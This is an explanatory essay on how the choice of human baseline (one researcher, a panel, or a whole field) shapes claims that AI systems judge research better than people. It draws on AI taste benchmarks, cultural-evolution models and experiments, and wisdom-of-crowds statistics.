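# One researcher or a whole field as the human baseline for AI research judgment

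## What is being compared when an AI is said to judge research better than people?

Research taste is the ability to judge, before anyone does the work, which questions, ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. A doctoral student uses it to choose a thesis problem, and a laboratory head uses it to decide which experiment gets the next month of computing time. People have begun to measure it because AI systems have taken over much of the other work in research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an account of how the company uses its own models, reports that the models were writing more than 80 per cent of the company's newly merged code as of May 2026. The company still considers research taste a human strength for now, because people are better at picking problems that matter, knowing which results to believe and recognising a dead end.

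Several groups have tested how close AI has come to human research judgment, and their main results differ. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave AI models and human experts the same machine-learning problems, and the best model needed less than half the experts' computing time to reach the same score. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had models choose between pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with experienced researchers on 60 per cent of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for a fellow researcher. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-written proposals with the papers that research communities later published, and found that the ideas in the proposals matched those papers at only 18 per cent of the human level.

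Some of this disagreement comes from the tasks, but a good deal comes from what "human" means. Each study uses a different baseline, meaning the human performance or experience with which someone compares an AI system. Jaffe and Sherburn use the best of at least two experts on each problem, Baig and colleagues use a colleague drawn at random, and Zhong and colleagues use an entire research community.

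The word "taste" also covers more than one skill. *TastyBench*, an earlier attempt at measurement, divides it into strategic taste (choosing a problem) and tactical taste (designing the experiments and reading the results). Jaffe and Sherburn fix the problem in advance, so they measure tactical taste. A model can do better than a person at one skill but not the other. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, report that the newest models design better studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly fail to pick better questions.

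### Verdicts and outcomes

An AI system gets whatever research taste it has largely from the field's written record, including papers, citations, publication decisions and reported results. A language model is first trained on a great deal of this material. Developers can then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of one task, and those examples need to have answers attached.

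Some of those answers are verdict labels, which state what people in the field decided. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, took their labels from citations. Each example pairs two papers from the same field and period, and the label names the one with clearly more citations. They formally define a paper's potential impact as the total number of citations it can be expected to receive over all the years after publication, and a good judge as one who picks the paper with the larger total. The labels in Baig and colleagues' test are also verdicts, but they come from a much smaller group of researchers, who scored proposals alone, argued over their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores.

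An outcome label records what happened when an experiment was run. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing methods from conference papers, such as two techniques for getting past a chatbot's safety training. The label for each pair is the method that won on more of the benchmarks on which the source paper compared them.

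The choice of label limits what anyone can conclude. If the field's own verdict defines the correct answers, the field scores 100 per cent by construction. A model may predict that verdict better than any single scientist can, but the test cannot show that the verdict was wrong. If everybody overlooked a good paper, a model that rated it highly would be marked wrong. Tong and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, noting that some high-potential papers gather few citations at first and become influential much later.

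With outcome labels, a model can be scored as correct even where the whole field was wrong, so they are better evidence for any claim that it surpasses human judgment. But they only show which of two methods scores higher, not whether the comparison was worth making, and correctly predicting the result of a dull experiment doesn't show taste. Wen and colleagues' outcomes also come from published papers, so they leave out experiments that nobody wrote up.

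### The argument from volume of feedback

The debate starts from an argument about quantity that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made in a brief online reply to a comment headed *On the Possibility of a Tastularity*. (A "tastularity" would be a runaway process in which AI systems keep doubling their own research taste, each doubling arriving sooner than the last.) Greenblatt wrote that it is very hard to train people to predict the results of tens of thousands of experiments. An AI system can get fairly clean feedback from the same experiments, because each prediction can be corrected against the actual result. A laboratory could then use the model's forecasts to skip experiments whose results are already close to certain and run the ones likely to teach it most.

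Greenblatt thought that training very good research taste might be somewhat tricky, and he had no firm view on how much it would speed up AI research. Wen and colleagues start from similar reasoning. They suggest that people build intuition through experience and that language models could build it more efficiently by reading countless papers and finding patterns that people miss. But Wen and colleagues get feedback from experiments that the field has already run and published, whereas under Greenblatt's argument an AI company could run tens of thousands of new experiments to get it.

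Oliver Sourbut, who has written about exploration in AI and in science, gives a reason why quantity would matter. He treats research taste as a set of rules of thumb for finding informative experiments, and holds that people can get these rules only from experience of experiments, either directly or second-hand through textbooks and conversations with experts. Anyone who wants to choose experiments better must therefore observe more of them, learn more from each, or deliberate longer with weak rules. Sourbut expects extra deliberation to help less and less, and quickly. He also thinks that taste goes stale as the frontier of a field moves away from the experiments on which people formed their rules, so even a model that absorbed every textbook would get only a temporary boost.

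On this account, Greenblatt is betting mainly on more observations. Sourbut noticed a difficulty with that bet when the observations come from other people. A model trained on an organisation's research logs and interviews would be competing with the combined experience of everyone who works there. That experience is larger than what the logs contain, and much of it is tacit and spread across many people.

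### Experience and performance

Greenblatt's argument is about experience, meaning how many experiments or verdicts each side has learned from. A claim that an AI system has superhuman taste is about performance, meaning how often each side correctly judges cases it has not seen. Writers easily move from the first to the second by assuming that a learner with a thousand times as much experience must be the better judge.

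The evidence gives little support to the idea that more experience is enough to make a better judge of research. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned two models on the same 6,000 pairs of research ideas. GPT-4.1 rose from about 52 per cent accuracy to 77 per cent, but the older GPT-3.5-turbo rose only from 45 to about 54. Before fine-tuning, even the strongest models they tried did no better than guessing, although their initial training had covered more loosely relevant text than any researcher could read in a lifetime.

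People may show a similar pattern. The commenter Greenblatt was answering guessed that the best researchers have perhaps ten times the taste of those at the 90th percentile, despite having nearly the same brains and years in the field. Nobody has measured this, but if it is even half true, the amount of experience explains rather little of the difference between a good scientist and a great one.

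Which comparison matters depends on who is asking. A laboratory deciding whose advice to follow needs to compare performance, regardless of how each adviser became good. Someone who wants to know whether machines learn from evidence as well as people do also has to compare how much evidence each learned from. A forecaster needs to know both performance and the amount of evidence, because a model whose judgment depends on a huge supply of human verdicts may stop improving when that supply runs short.

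### Which humans?

Most readers of a headline about AI and "human experts" will picture a typical researcher. To estimate how such a person performs, testers can average many experts who work alone, or draw one at random, as Baig and colleagues did. Choosing unrepresentative moments can skew the estimate. Anthropic went through its researchers' working sessions with Claude, its AI model, picked out 129 points at which the researcher had taken a detour, and asked various models for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, judged the best model's choice better than the human's 64 per cent of the time. Anthropic cautions that the comparison is not like-for-like, because it deliberately selected moments when the human choice left room for improvement.

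A top researcher is a harder standard, and identifying one is also difficult. Hall and Myers named theirs in advance. Wen and colleagues chose theirs afterwards, keeping for each topic the expert who had scored best on the test questions themselves, so luck raises the human score somewhat. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts for eight problems and took the best attempt on each. Their "expert" is a composite, probably stronger across all eight problems than any one of the 24 would have been.

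Testers can also pool the separate judgments of a small panel of experts, for example by majority vote. Wen and colleagues also did this, with five experts per topic and 45 pairs of ideas, and their results show how much the conclusion depends on the baseline. The panel's majority picked the winner in 22 of the 45 pairs, the composite of best experts in 27, and the AI system in 29. The system led the panel by seven pairs but the composite by only two, which is very weak evidence that it is better than the composite.

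The field's aggregate verdict is a broader baseline than a panel. It combines the decisions thousands of scientists make when they cite, review and choose their next project. Tong and colleagues score judgments against this verdict, so they cannot also use it as the human baseline. Zhong and colleagues made it a baseline by freezing the literature at the end of 2025, having AI systems write proposals from it, and measuring how closely those proposals resembled the papers that the same communities published in 2026. The human level in their test is the degree to which the 2026 papers resemble one another. Resemblance is an awkward measure of quality, because a community can spend a year on the wrong thing, but expert reviewers who did not know which texts were AI-written also rated the proposals below the papers.

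The most demanding possible baseline is the strongest solution anyone in the field has found to a problem, however many groups failed first. This baseline requires a problem that many people have already worked hard on. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote problems with no solutions online so that a model could not look up the answers. This also rules out a comparison with the field's best work, because the field had never tried those problems.

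### Fifty projects and 720,000 comparisons

Suppose that a scientist completes 50 projects in a career, which is a generous assumption. In *Historical comparison of gender inequality in scientific careers across countries and disciplines*, Huang, Gates and colleagues (2020) reconstructed about 1.5 million completed publishing careers and found an average of 13.2 papers for men and 9.6 for women, at roughly 1.3 papers a year for both. At that rate, 50 papers would take 38 years. Papers and projects are different units, though, since some projects yield several papers and others yield none.

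Tong and colleagues assembled 720,341 paper comparisons to train their AI judge, about 14,400 times as many as the 50 projects. By that count, the judge seems to have had more examples to learn from.

This ratio is shaky. One comparison consists of two titles, two abstracts and a single verdict, while a project involves months of wrong turns and repairs that no abstract mentions. The ratio also leaves out what scientists read. Researchers surveyed in *Seeking, Reading, and Use of Scholarly Articles* (2019) reported about 239 article readings a year on average, or some 9,000 over 38 years. Counting these on the human side lowers the ratio from 14,400 to about 80. (Heavy readers raise the average considerably, and the median respondent reported about half as many.) The AI count is also too low, because the models had already been trained on a wide range of text before Tong and colleagues began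 to train them.

The comparison changes when the baseline is the whole community that wrote the 2.1 million papers from which Tong and colleagues built their comparisons. If each paper stands for one project, the community has completed nearly three projects for every comparison in the training set, so it has a larger volume of experience than the model. Producing that many papers would take 42,000 careers of 50 projects each, even if every scientist worked alone. The labels also come from the community, because they reflect researchers' decisions about which papers were more worth citing. The model therefore has far more experience than one scientist, but only a compressed sample of the community's.

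Defenders of the one-person baseline can answer that scientists also borrow their judgment, from supervisors, textbooks and colleagues, and that nobody marks them down for it. Opponents can object that the pooled verdicts of thousands of people should beat one person's, so a model's win may reveal more about pooling than about the model. Greenblatt's version of the argument complicates both positions, because a model that learned from its own new experiments would depend less on the community. For models trained on what a field has already written, the dispute is whether a model that drew on so many people's work can fairly be compared with one scientist, or only with the community that produced that work.

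## How much of one scientist's judgment comes from other people?

If scientists borrow most of their judgment from other people, a count of their own projects understates the experience behind that judgment. Nobody has measured how much of their research taste scientists learn from others. The nearest evidence comes from cultural evolution, the study of how skills such as toolmaking survive and improve as one generation learns from another. Researchers in that field have a mathematical model and laboratory experiments, but they still disagree about whether the model explains the archaeological record.

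### Cumulative culture and the collective brain

The foragers of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps. The work took seven tools, four kinds of wood and six other materials, according to *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004). Small mistakes in straightening the wood or attaching the feathers could spoil the arrow, so a toolmaker working alone would have been unlikely to discover the whole procedure. Anthropologists use the term cumulative culture for knowledge and skill like this, which improve over generations because people copy, modify and pass on what others did.

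Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016), in *Innovation in the collective brain*, argue that modern inventions arise in much the same way. They call a population a "collective brain" when its linked members produce innovations that none would produce alone. On this view, an inventor is mostly a person in whom several existing ideas happen to come together. At least 22 people had made incandescent light bulbs before Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan got the credit. Charles Goodyear discovered how to harden rubber when he accidentally touched some to a hot stove, but he could see the value of the accident because he already knew from contact with a rubber company what was wrong with ordinary rubber.

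Muthukrishna and Henrich name three influences on how fast a collective brain innovates. The first is sociality, or how many people there are and how well connected they are. A larger population is more likely to contain someone with a useful idea, and better connections make that idea more likely to reach people with other ideas. The second is how accurately people copy each other, because a population can't build on a technique that learners keep getting wrong. Teaching, writing and printing all improve accuracy. The third is variety. Most departures from normal practice fail, but the population keeps the gains as long as people copy the successes and ignore the failures.

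A drawback of more connection is that it can reduce the variety of ideas people pursue. In *What Makes Us Smart?*, Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) give the example of electric cars, which made up more than a third of the cars manufactured in the United States in 1900. Ford's Model T then beat them on price and range, nearly everybody adopted petrol, and electric cars largely disappeared from American roads for a century. A less connected population might have kept working on both kinds of car.

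Much of this rests on well-chosen stories. Muthukrishna and Henrich acknowledge that nobody has taken a random sample of innovations and worked out how many came from luck or from combining existing ideas. Henrich's model and the laboratory experiments are attempts to provide firmer evidence.

### Henrich's model of learning with errors

Henrich built the model to explain a puzzle about Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians' toolkit had only about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians on the mainland, 200 kilometres to the north, had almost all of these and hundreds more. Tasmanians had also once made bone tools, which vanish from the archaeological record about 3,500 years ago.

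In the model, a population contains N learners, each with some level of skill. Everyone in the next generation tries to copy the most skilled person, and most of them fall short. The loss in copying, α, is the distance between that person's skill and the most common result among the learners. The spread, β, measures how widely the learners' results differ. Henrich draws each result from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail, so a few lucky or inventive learners end up more skilled than the person they copied.

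The formula follows from two properties of this curve. Its average lies 0.577β above its peak, so the average learner ends up α − 0.577β below the teacher. The best of N learners, meanwhile, can expect to finish β ln N above the average, where ln is the natural logarithm. That person becomes the next teacher. Subtracting the loss from the lead gives the change in average skill per generation:

Change = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

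Skill holds steady when the change is zero, which means that α = β(0.577 + ln N). Dividing by β and solving for N gives the break-even population:

N* = exp(α/β − 0.577)

The ratio α/β measures how hard a skill is to learn from someone else. The break-even population is exp(4.423), or about 83 people, when the ratio is 5, and exp(6.423), or about 616, when it is 7. A community of 300 would keep improving at the easier skill while gradually losing the harder one. Henrich estimated that roughly 800 Tasmanians were learning any one skill. By the same formula, a population of that size could sustain skills with a ratio of up to about 7.3.

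Each additional person helps less as the community grows. Doubling N adds about 0.69β to the change per generation, whether the community goes from 50 to 100 or from 5,000 to 10,000. Difficulty has a much steeper effect, since each increase of 1 in α/β multiplies the break-even population by about 2.7.

The same curve also shows that few learners surpass their teacher. With a ratio of 5, about one in 150 does, and with a ratio of 7, about one in 1,100. The rest end up worse, but a large enough population still improves because the next generation copies only the best. If research taste worked like this, a field's judgment could improve even though most of its scientists would never match the best judge they learned from.

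It is doubtful that taste works like this, because Henrich's learners always know whom to copy. Neighbours can see within a season whose net catches the most fish, but it can take many years to find out whose choice of research problems was good. Meanwhile, a young scientist may copy a confident supervisor who was just lucky.

### Laboratory tests

Experimenters can reproduce the process in an afternoon by having volunteers learn from one another in turn. *Bigger groups make better tools*, in Science News Explores, describes a 2013 experiment in which Maxime Derex and colleagues at the University of Montpellier put 366 male students into groups of two, four, eight or 16. The students watched a video on how to make an arrowhead or a fishing net, then tried to draw these tools in a computer game. The net was harder. Larger groups were more likely to improve their tools, less likely to let them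 get worse, and more likely to keep making both kinds.

Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups had done worse. They objected that a group of 16 is more likely than a pair to include someone who can still draw a net, so it should keep the skill more often even if its members are individually no better.

Derex (2014), in *Derex et al. reply*, estimated that a single player had an 80 per cent chance of ending the game on the simple tool. If players acted independently, the chance that everybody in a group did so would be 64 per cent for a pair (0.8 × 0.8) and about 3 per cent for a group of 16 (0.8 to the power of 16). The actual results were close to these figures. The reply treats this as support for the theory, which says that group size matters mainly because the members of a larger group are less likely to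 all lose a skill. Members of larger groups were also somewhat more likely to draw nets, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment therefore shows that a larger group is more likely to include someone who keeps a skill, but it gives only weak evidence that being in a larger group makes a person more skilled.

*Sociality influences cultural complexity* (Muthukrishna, Shulman and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment that bears more directly on individuals, in which learners could study either one person from the previous generation or five. According to *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*, each generation in the five-teacher version had five beginners, who could each watch five predecessors. Their skill built up markedly more over the generations than in chains with one teacher and one learner. Learners paid most attention to the most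 successful predecessor but also borrowed from the next best. In another experiment, the first generation consisted of trained experts. Skill declined over later generations, faster and further when each learner had only one person to copy.

This suggests that doctoral students benefit from having several people to learn from. But five teachers provide both more information and a choice of whom to believe, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Derex and Mesoudi, in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution within Evolving Population Structures*, also point out that Henrich's learners each copy one person and never combine techniques. The result therefore supports the general idea of a collective brain better than it supports his equation.

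By 2020, when Derex and Mesoudi reviewed the field, five experiments from four research groups had found that larger groups did better. But in an experiment with paper planes, participants watched one, two or four earlier participants, and flight distance improved only when they watched one. Those with several people to watch had to give each 90 seconds, in random order, and couldn't concentrate on the best. Fay, De Kleine and colleagues, who ran the experiment, accept in *Reply to Martens* (2019) that cues such as prestige might plausibly have helped the larger groups. Access to more people may do little for a learner who can't choose which of them to learn from.

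These experiments all measure how well people perform a task, but a later one, with French university students, also measured whether they understood it. The students adjusted a wheel with four spokes and a movable weight on each, to make it roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. They worked in 14 chains of five people. Each student had five attempts, and everyone after the first in a chain could see the previous person's last two settings and their results. The average speed on the last attempt rose from 123.6 metres per hour for the first student in a chain to 145.7 for the fifth, close to the physical maximum of about 154.

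After their attempts, the students looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would reach the bottom first. Later students had inherited much better wheels but were no better at judging wheels. First-generation students got 4.6 right on average, and fifth-generation students got 4.5. Wen and colleagues asked the same kind of prediction question about research methods.

In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory. This did not make the wheels improve faster, though understanding was slightly better at the end of these chains. A wheel's speed depends on how close the weights sit to the axle and where the wheel's centre of mass lies. Only six of the 56 students who inherited a theory received one that covered both factors. Those who inherited a theory about one factor got better at questions about that factor and worse at questions about the other.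 They had mostly tried wheels that fitted the theory, so they saw little evidence of the other factor's effect.

The comparison with science is limited because a scientist inherits far more than two settings and a note, and may have years of conversation in which to learn why something works. No student made 25 attempts alone, so the experiment also can't show that a chain of five beats one persistent person. But it does show that people can inherit the products of good judgment without the judgment itself. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* makes a similar point about ordinary life, where people understand, at best, only part of how most things around them work.

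### The dispute over population size

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) made the sharpest criticism of Henrich's model in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*. They object first to the assumption that everyone copies the best person. In simulations where learners copy only their parents, or whatever most people do, the link between population size and skill disappears. When learners copy people at random, the link holds only for some population sizes. Vaesen and colleagues cite studies of small societies in which children learn mostly from their parents, and argue that prehistoric people probably did the same.

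They also dispute the Tasmanian story. Bone points are the only type of artefact the Tasmanians are known to have given up, and making one took little more than breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. The Tasmanians kept making woven baskets and seaworthy bark canoes, which were harder to make. If a shrinking population loses its most difficult skills first, the baskets and canoes should have disappeared before the bone points.

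Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that had compared population size with at least one rival explanation for complex tools, such as the risk of food shortage. Two supported the population theory, one with ten groups in Oceania and the other with 45 small food-producing societies. The remaining six found no relationship between population size and tool complexity once they took the rival explanations into account.

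Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied later that year, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, that the 2004 paper had already dealt with learning from parents. If learners copy the best person a fraction p of the time and a parent otherwise, the change in skill is p times the original formula. With p at 0.2, skill changes at a fifth of the speed, but the break-even population stays the same. Population size stops mattering only when p is zero, and Henrich and colleagues cite field studies in which people start with their parents' methods and then switch if they see somebody doing better. Their formula assumes that copying a parent involves no loss on average. If children also fell short of their parents, the break-even population would be larger.

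Henrich and colleagues answer that most of the unfavourable studies counted the wrong people. The theory concerns everyone who shares information, which may include several neighbouring groups, but these studies used census figures for each group separately. This is a fair point, but it makes the theory hard to test, because archaeologists can rarely tell how many people a vanished society exchanged ideas with. Partly for this reason, Derex and Mesoudi describe the real-world evidence as mixed. The theory still has firm opponents, including Read and Andersson (2020), who argue in *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution* that the model works as claimed only if some people reach implausibly high levels of skill.

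This dispute matters less for research taste than its intensity suggests, because both sides agree that people get most of their skill from others. Even a child who learns only from a parent gets nearly everything that way. The two sides disagree about whether a larger community gives each generation more to learn. If Vaesen and colleagues are right, a scientist in a field of 10,000 people may pick up no better judgment than one in a field of 500, but both will still get their judgment from other people.

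### How researchers pass on taste

Newcomers to research have too few projects of their own to learn from. An experiment may give feedback within hours or days, but it can take months to learn whether a research idea was good. One researcher in AI interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, compares newcomers to a network at the start of training, which needs many varied examples before it becomes useful. This researcher therefore advises them to get extra examples from other people. Before asking a mentor which of two experiments to run, they should predict the answer and the reasons for it, then examine anything in the mentor's response that surprises them. They can also guess a paper's methods and results before reading on.

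Apprentice scientists learn from the same kinds of examples that developers use to train AI judges. A mentor's opinion is a verdict label, and the result in a paper is an outcome label. Published papers leave out most of the failures, for apprentices as well as for AI judges.

Examples borrowed from a mentor can quickly outnumber a student's own. As a rough estimate, a doctoral student who predicts two of a mentor's answers a week, for 45 weeks a year, will have collected 450 answers after five years. At the average publishing rate of 1.3 papers a year, the same student will have produced six or seven papers. The ratio of about 70 to one exaggerates the mentor's share, because a student learns far more from a finished project than from a single remark. The 450 answers also all come from one person, so any blind spot the mentor has affects the whole set.

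History offers some evidence that shared reading leads people to the same ideas. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace arrived at natural selection separately, but both had read Thomas Malthus on population and Robert Chambers's *Vestiges of the Natural History of Creation*, and both had travelled widely among islands. Muthukrishna and Henrich take such cases as a sign that discoveries come from ideas already in circulation. But Darwin and Wallace were also studying the same living world, and two careful observers might reach the same correct theory without having read the same books. Simultaneous discovery therefore can't show how much of a scientist's thinking comes from other people and how much from observation.

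Henrich and Muthukrishna describe a study by Winkler and colleagues that combined American patents with census data from 1880 to 1940. People with the same surname produced more patents when they lived in counties with a greater mix of surnames, which the study used as a stand-in for variety of background and occupation. Inventive people may have moved to such places, so Winkler and colleagues also looked at immigration that depended on accidents such as famines abroad and the routes of new railways. If their interpretation is right, the same sort of person becomes more inventive in more varied company. But patent counts don't show whether the inventors had become better at choosing what to work on.

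### Is one career an independent sample?

If most of a scientist's taste comes from others, a career does not seem to be an independent sample of experience, just as five people from one household are not five independent opinions in a poll. Scientists choose projects and interpret results using rules of thumb that earlier researchers worked out over thousands of projects. Counting only the 50 projects of a career therefore leaves out most of the experience behind the judgment. Two scientists from the same laboratory would also share many of their mistakes, so averaging their judgments would cancel out less of the error.

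The obvious objection to crediting a single scientist with a whole field's experience is that nobody can absorb more than a small fraction of what the field knows. The 9,000 or so articles that a scientist might read in a career come to roughly 0.4 per cent of the papers behind Tong and colleagues' training set, even if the articles are all different and all come from that collection. Henrich and Muthukrishna say that as human knowledge outgrew what a single brain could hold, societies divided it among their members. Vaesen and colleagues likewise note that specialists need to master only a few complex tasks, so a society can have a complex culture without anyone in it knowing very much of it.

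The objection is right about how much a scientist knows, but it doesn't show that the scientist's judgment is independent of other people. In Henrich's model, each learner copies one person, so in a community of 616 a learner studies less than 0.2 per cent of the members. Yet that teacher is good only because learners in every earlier generation had hundreds of people to choose from. Similarly, a student who reads one excellent textbook benefits from the work of thousands of researchers whose papers the student will never read, because the textbook leaves out what failed.

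The student gets conclusions this way, usually without the failures behind them. The wheel experiment suggests that conclusions alone can be enough to do good work but not to judge a new case. A scientist taught that a certain kind of experiment never works may benefit from that rule for years and be unable to tell when it has stopped being true. People learn to tell mainly from their own failed projects, or from a colleague willing to talk about theirs. So the 50 projects may matter more than their number suggests, at least on questions where the field's accepted views are out of date.

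Inheritance also can't explain why scientists differ in judgment. Students in the same department read much the same papers and often share supervisors, yet some become far better judges of research than others. The difference must come from something else, such as talent, luck, their own projects or how carefully they learned from those papers and supervisors.

A direct test would compare how often students of the same supervisor agree when judging the same proposals with how often students of different supervisors in the same field do. If supervisors pass on much of their taste, students who shared one should agree noticeably more often. Existing figures can't settle this. The agreement that Baig and colleagues estimated between fellow researchers presumably came partly from real differences in the quality of the proposals and partly from shared training, and nobody knows how much came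 from each.

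## Does a field judge research better than its members?

Scientists who learned from the same supervisors and textbooks will make some of the same mistakes, so it isn't obvious that a thousand of them judge research much better than one. A field can still outdo its members in two ways. It can combine their judgments, so that errors in opposite directions cancel out. It can also divide their effort, which can help without improving anyone's judgment, because somebody is then working on the right idea even when most people prefer the wrong one.

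### Combining judgments

Suppose three researchers forecast how many points a new method will add to a benchmark score. They forecast 6, 12 and 15, and the true figure is 10. The average forecast is 11, which is off by 1, while the best individual forecast is off by 2.

Statisticians usually square such misses, so that large errors count heavily. The three squared errors are 16, 4 and 25, with an average of 15. The variance of the forecasts, meaning their average squared distance from their own average of 11, is 14. Subtracting 14 from 15 leaves 1, which is the squared error of the average forecast. The same subtraction works for any set of forecasts:

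Squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the forecasts

Each person's error is the difference between their forecast and the group average plus the difference between the group average and the truth. Squaring this sum gives the square of each difference plus a cross term. Over the whole group the cross terms cancel, because differences from an average always add up to zero. The average squared error is therefore the variance plus the squared error of the average, and rearranging gives the formula.

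The squared error of the average forecast equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their forecasts. Variance is never negative, so the average forecast's error can't be larger than the members' average error, and the difference grows as they disagree more. The average can easily do worse than the best member, though nobody knows beforehand who that will be. For example, if the true value is 10 and the forecasts are 10, 14 and 15, the average is 13, with a squared error of 9, while the first forecaster is exactly right.

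Tests of research taste often ask for a choice between two options instead of a number, and majority voting has no such guarantee. If five people err independently, their majority is right 68 per cent of the time when each is right 60 per cent of the time, but only 41 per cent when each is right 45 per cent of the time. Voting helps only when the voters tend to be right more than half the time, which may be why Wen and colleagues' panels did no better than chance.

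### Academics as forecasters

Economists have measured how much averaging helps when academics predict experiments. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) asked experts and non-experts to forecast the results of 15 versions of an experiment on how hard people work. Some versions varied the pay per unit of work, and others used psychological incentives. The experts' average forecast was close to the actual results and beat 96 per cent of the individual forecasts.

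About one forecaster in 25 did better than the average forecast, and a committee could not have identified them by their credentials. Citations, academic rank, field and experience of similar experiments did not correlate with accuracy. Effort, confidence and demonstrated ability predicted accuracy better.

The number of questions probably explains some of the average's lead. A person who is lucky on one forecast is unlikely to be lucky on 15. *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale*, which draws on more than 500,000 answers from nearly 2,000 people, found that the margin by which crowds beat the average individual varied widely across questions. But the crowds were more consistent than individuals, so they did considerably better over a full set of questions. Choosing one research project is more like answering a single question, while directing a laboratory for ten years is more like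 answering the whole set.

DellaVigna and Pope also found that experts as a group forecast the size of the effects better than non-experts did, but were no better at ranking the 15 versions. Someone with time for only one experiment mainly needs the ranking. If this result holds elsewhere, a field's experts may have a good idea of how large effects usually are but little skill at telling which of two ideas will do better.

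Predicting whether a result will replicate is closer to what scientists do when they decide which published results to build on. Before a team repeats a set of published experiments, the organisers can invite other scientists to trade contracts that pay out only if a given result holds up, and then treat the price as a probability. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled four such projects in the social and behavioural sciences. The markets predicted 73 per cent of 103 outcomes correctly. Prices correlated with the outcomes at 0.58 and simple survey averages at 0.56, so trading added very little.

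Markets improved forecasts of world events more. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* reports a tournament in which more than 2,400 people forecast 261 geopolitical events, and market prices beat the simple average of the forecasts people submitted in polls. But the polls beat the markets once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records. Weighting people by their past accuracy requires a track record, which forecasters of world events can build in a year or two but scientists who judge research directions may need a decade to build.

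### Mistakes in common

Averaging cancels errors only to the extent that people make different ones. Suppose that each judge's errors scatter around the truth with variance σ², and that any two judges' errors have a correlation of ρ. A correlation of 0 means that their errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they always make the same error. The average of n judges then has this error variance:

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

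The formula comes from the variance of the sum of the n judges' errors, which has n terms of σ² and n(n − 1) terms of ρσ². Averaging the errors divides this variance by n². One can also think of each error as the sum of a shared part, with variance ρσ², and a personal part, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Adding judges shrinks the average of the personal parts towards zero but doesn't change the shared part.

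With ρ at 0.3, even an enormous crowd has an error variance of 0.3σ², the same as about 3.3 (1/0.3) independent judges. The table gives the equivalent number of independent judges for a crowd at different correlations.

| Correlation of errors | 5 judges | 20 judges | 1,000 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

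The correlation of 0.3 is only an illustration, but any sizeable correlation makes most of a large crowd redundant. At 0.3, five judges provide two-thirds of the benefit of a thousand. The quality of the judges soon matters more than their number. If five people each had an error variance one-third lower than everyone else's, with the same correlation, their average would beat that of a crowd of any size (0.293σ² against at least 0.3σ²).

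*The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (Mannes, Soll and Larrick, 2012) reports four studies of well-chosen groups of three to six experts. The average judgment of such a group was almost certain to be more accurate than that of its best member, and it regularly beat the average of much larger crowds. A panel of a few journal editors may therefore be a fairly high baseline for an AI system, if there is a sound way to choose the editors.

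Even the formula is optimistic, because it assumes that errors centre on the truth. If a whole field overrates a fashionable method, everyone's forecasts will be too high, and adding more forecasters won't reduce that shared error.

Fields seem to differ in how much error their members share. *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results* examines published claims about how drugs affect genes. Claims held up less often when they came from communities with overlapping authors and similar methods than from more independent teams. Someone who counts papers to find out what a field believes will miss that ten papers by the same circle of people may be worth only two or three independent confirmations.

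### Does diversity beat ability?

In 2004, Lu Hong and Scott Page argued that a group of varied problem solvers can beat a group of the most able ones. In their computer models, randomly selected groups of 10, 20 and 40 outperformed groups of the best individual solvers, according to the University of Michigan's *Diverse groups find better solutions to problems, U-M researcher says*. If that were true of scientists, a field's ordinary members would add something that its best researchers could not.

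The problem solvers in the simulation are simple rules that search for the highest of 2,000 points of random height on a circle. Each rule is an ordered list of three different step lengths between 1 and 20, which makes 6,840 possible rules. The rule 12, 4, 13 checks the point 12 ahead and moves there if that point is higher. It then does the same with 4 and 13, and repeats the cycle until none of the three steps leads higher. In a group, another rule takes over where the last one stopped.

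In 2014, the mathematician Abigail Thompson reran this simulation in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* and got the same result. Her printed examples show why. The ten best rules use only ten different step lengths between them, while ten random rules use 19 of the possible 20. A group gets stuck only at a point where none of its step lengths leads higher. When heights are random, a point has a 1 in 11 chance of being higher than ten others and a 1 in 20 chance of being higher than 19 others, so the best rules have about 180 places to get stuck and the random rules have about 100.

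Thompson nevertheless rejected the conclusion that diversity explained the random group's win. Hong and Page rated two rules as more diverse when they differed in more positions. Thompson built groups with the highest possible rating, and they did worse than the median of 200 random groups. She concluded that the simulation shows a familiar benefit of randomness in algorithms. But the rating is a poor measure of variety. It scores the rules 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2 as completely different, although they contain the same three steps. A count of distinct step lengths does explain why the random group won, so Thompson's test is stronger evidence against the rating than against the idea that diversity helped.

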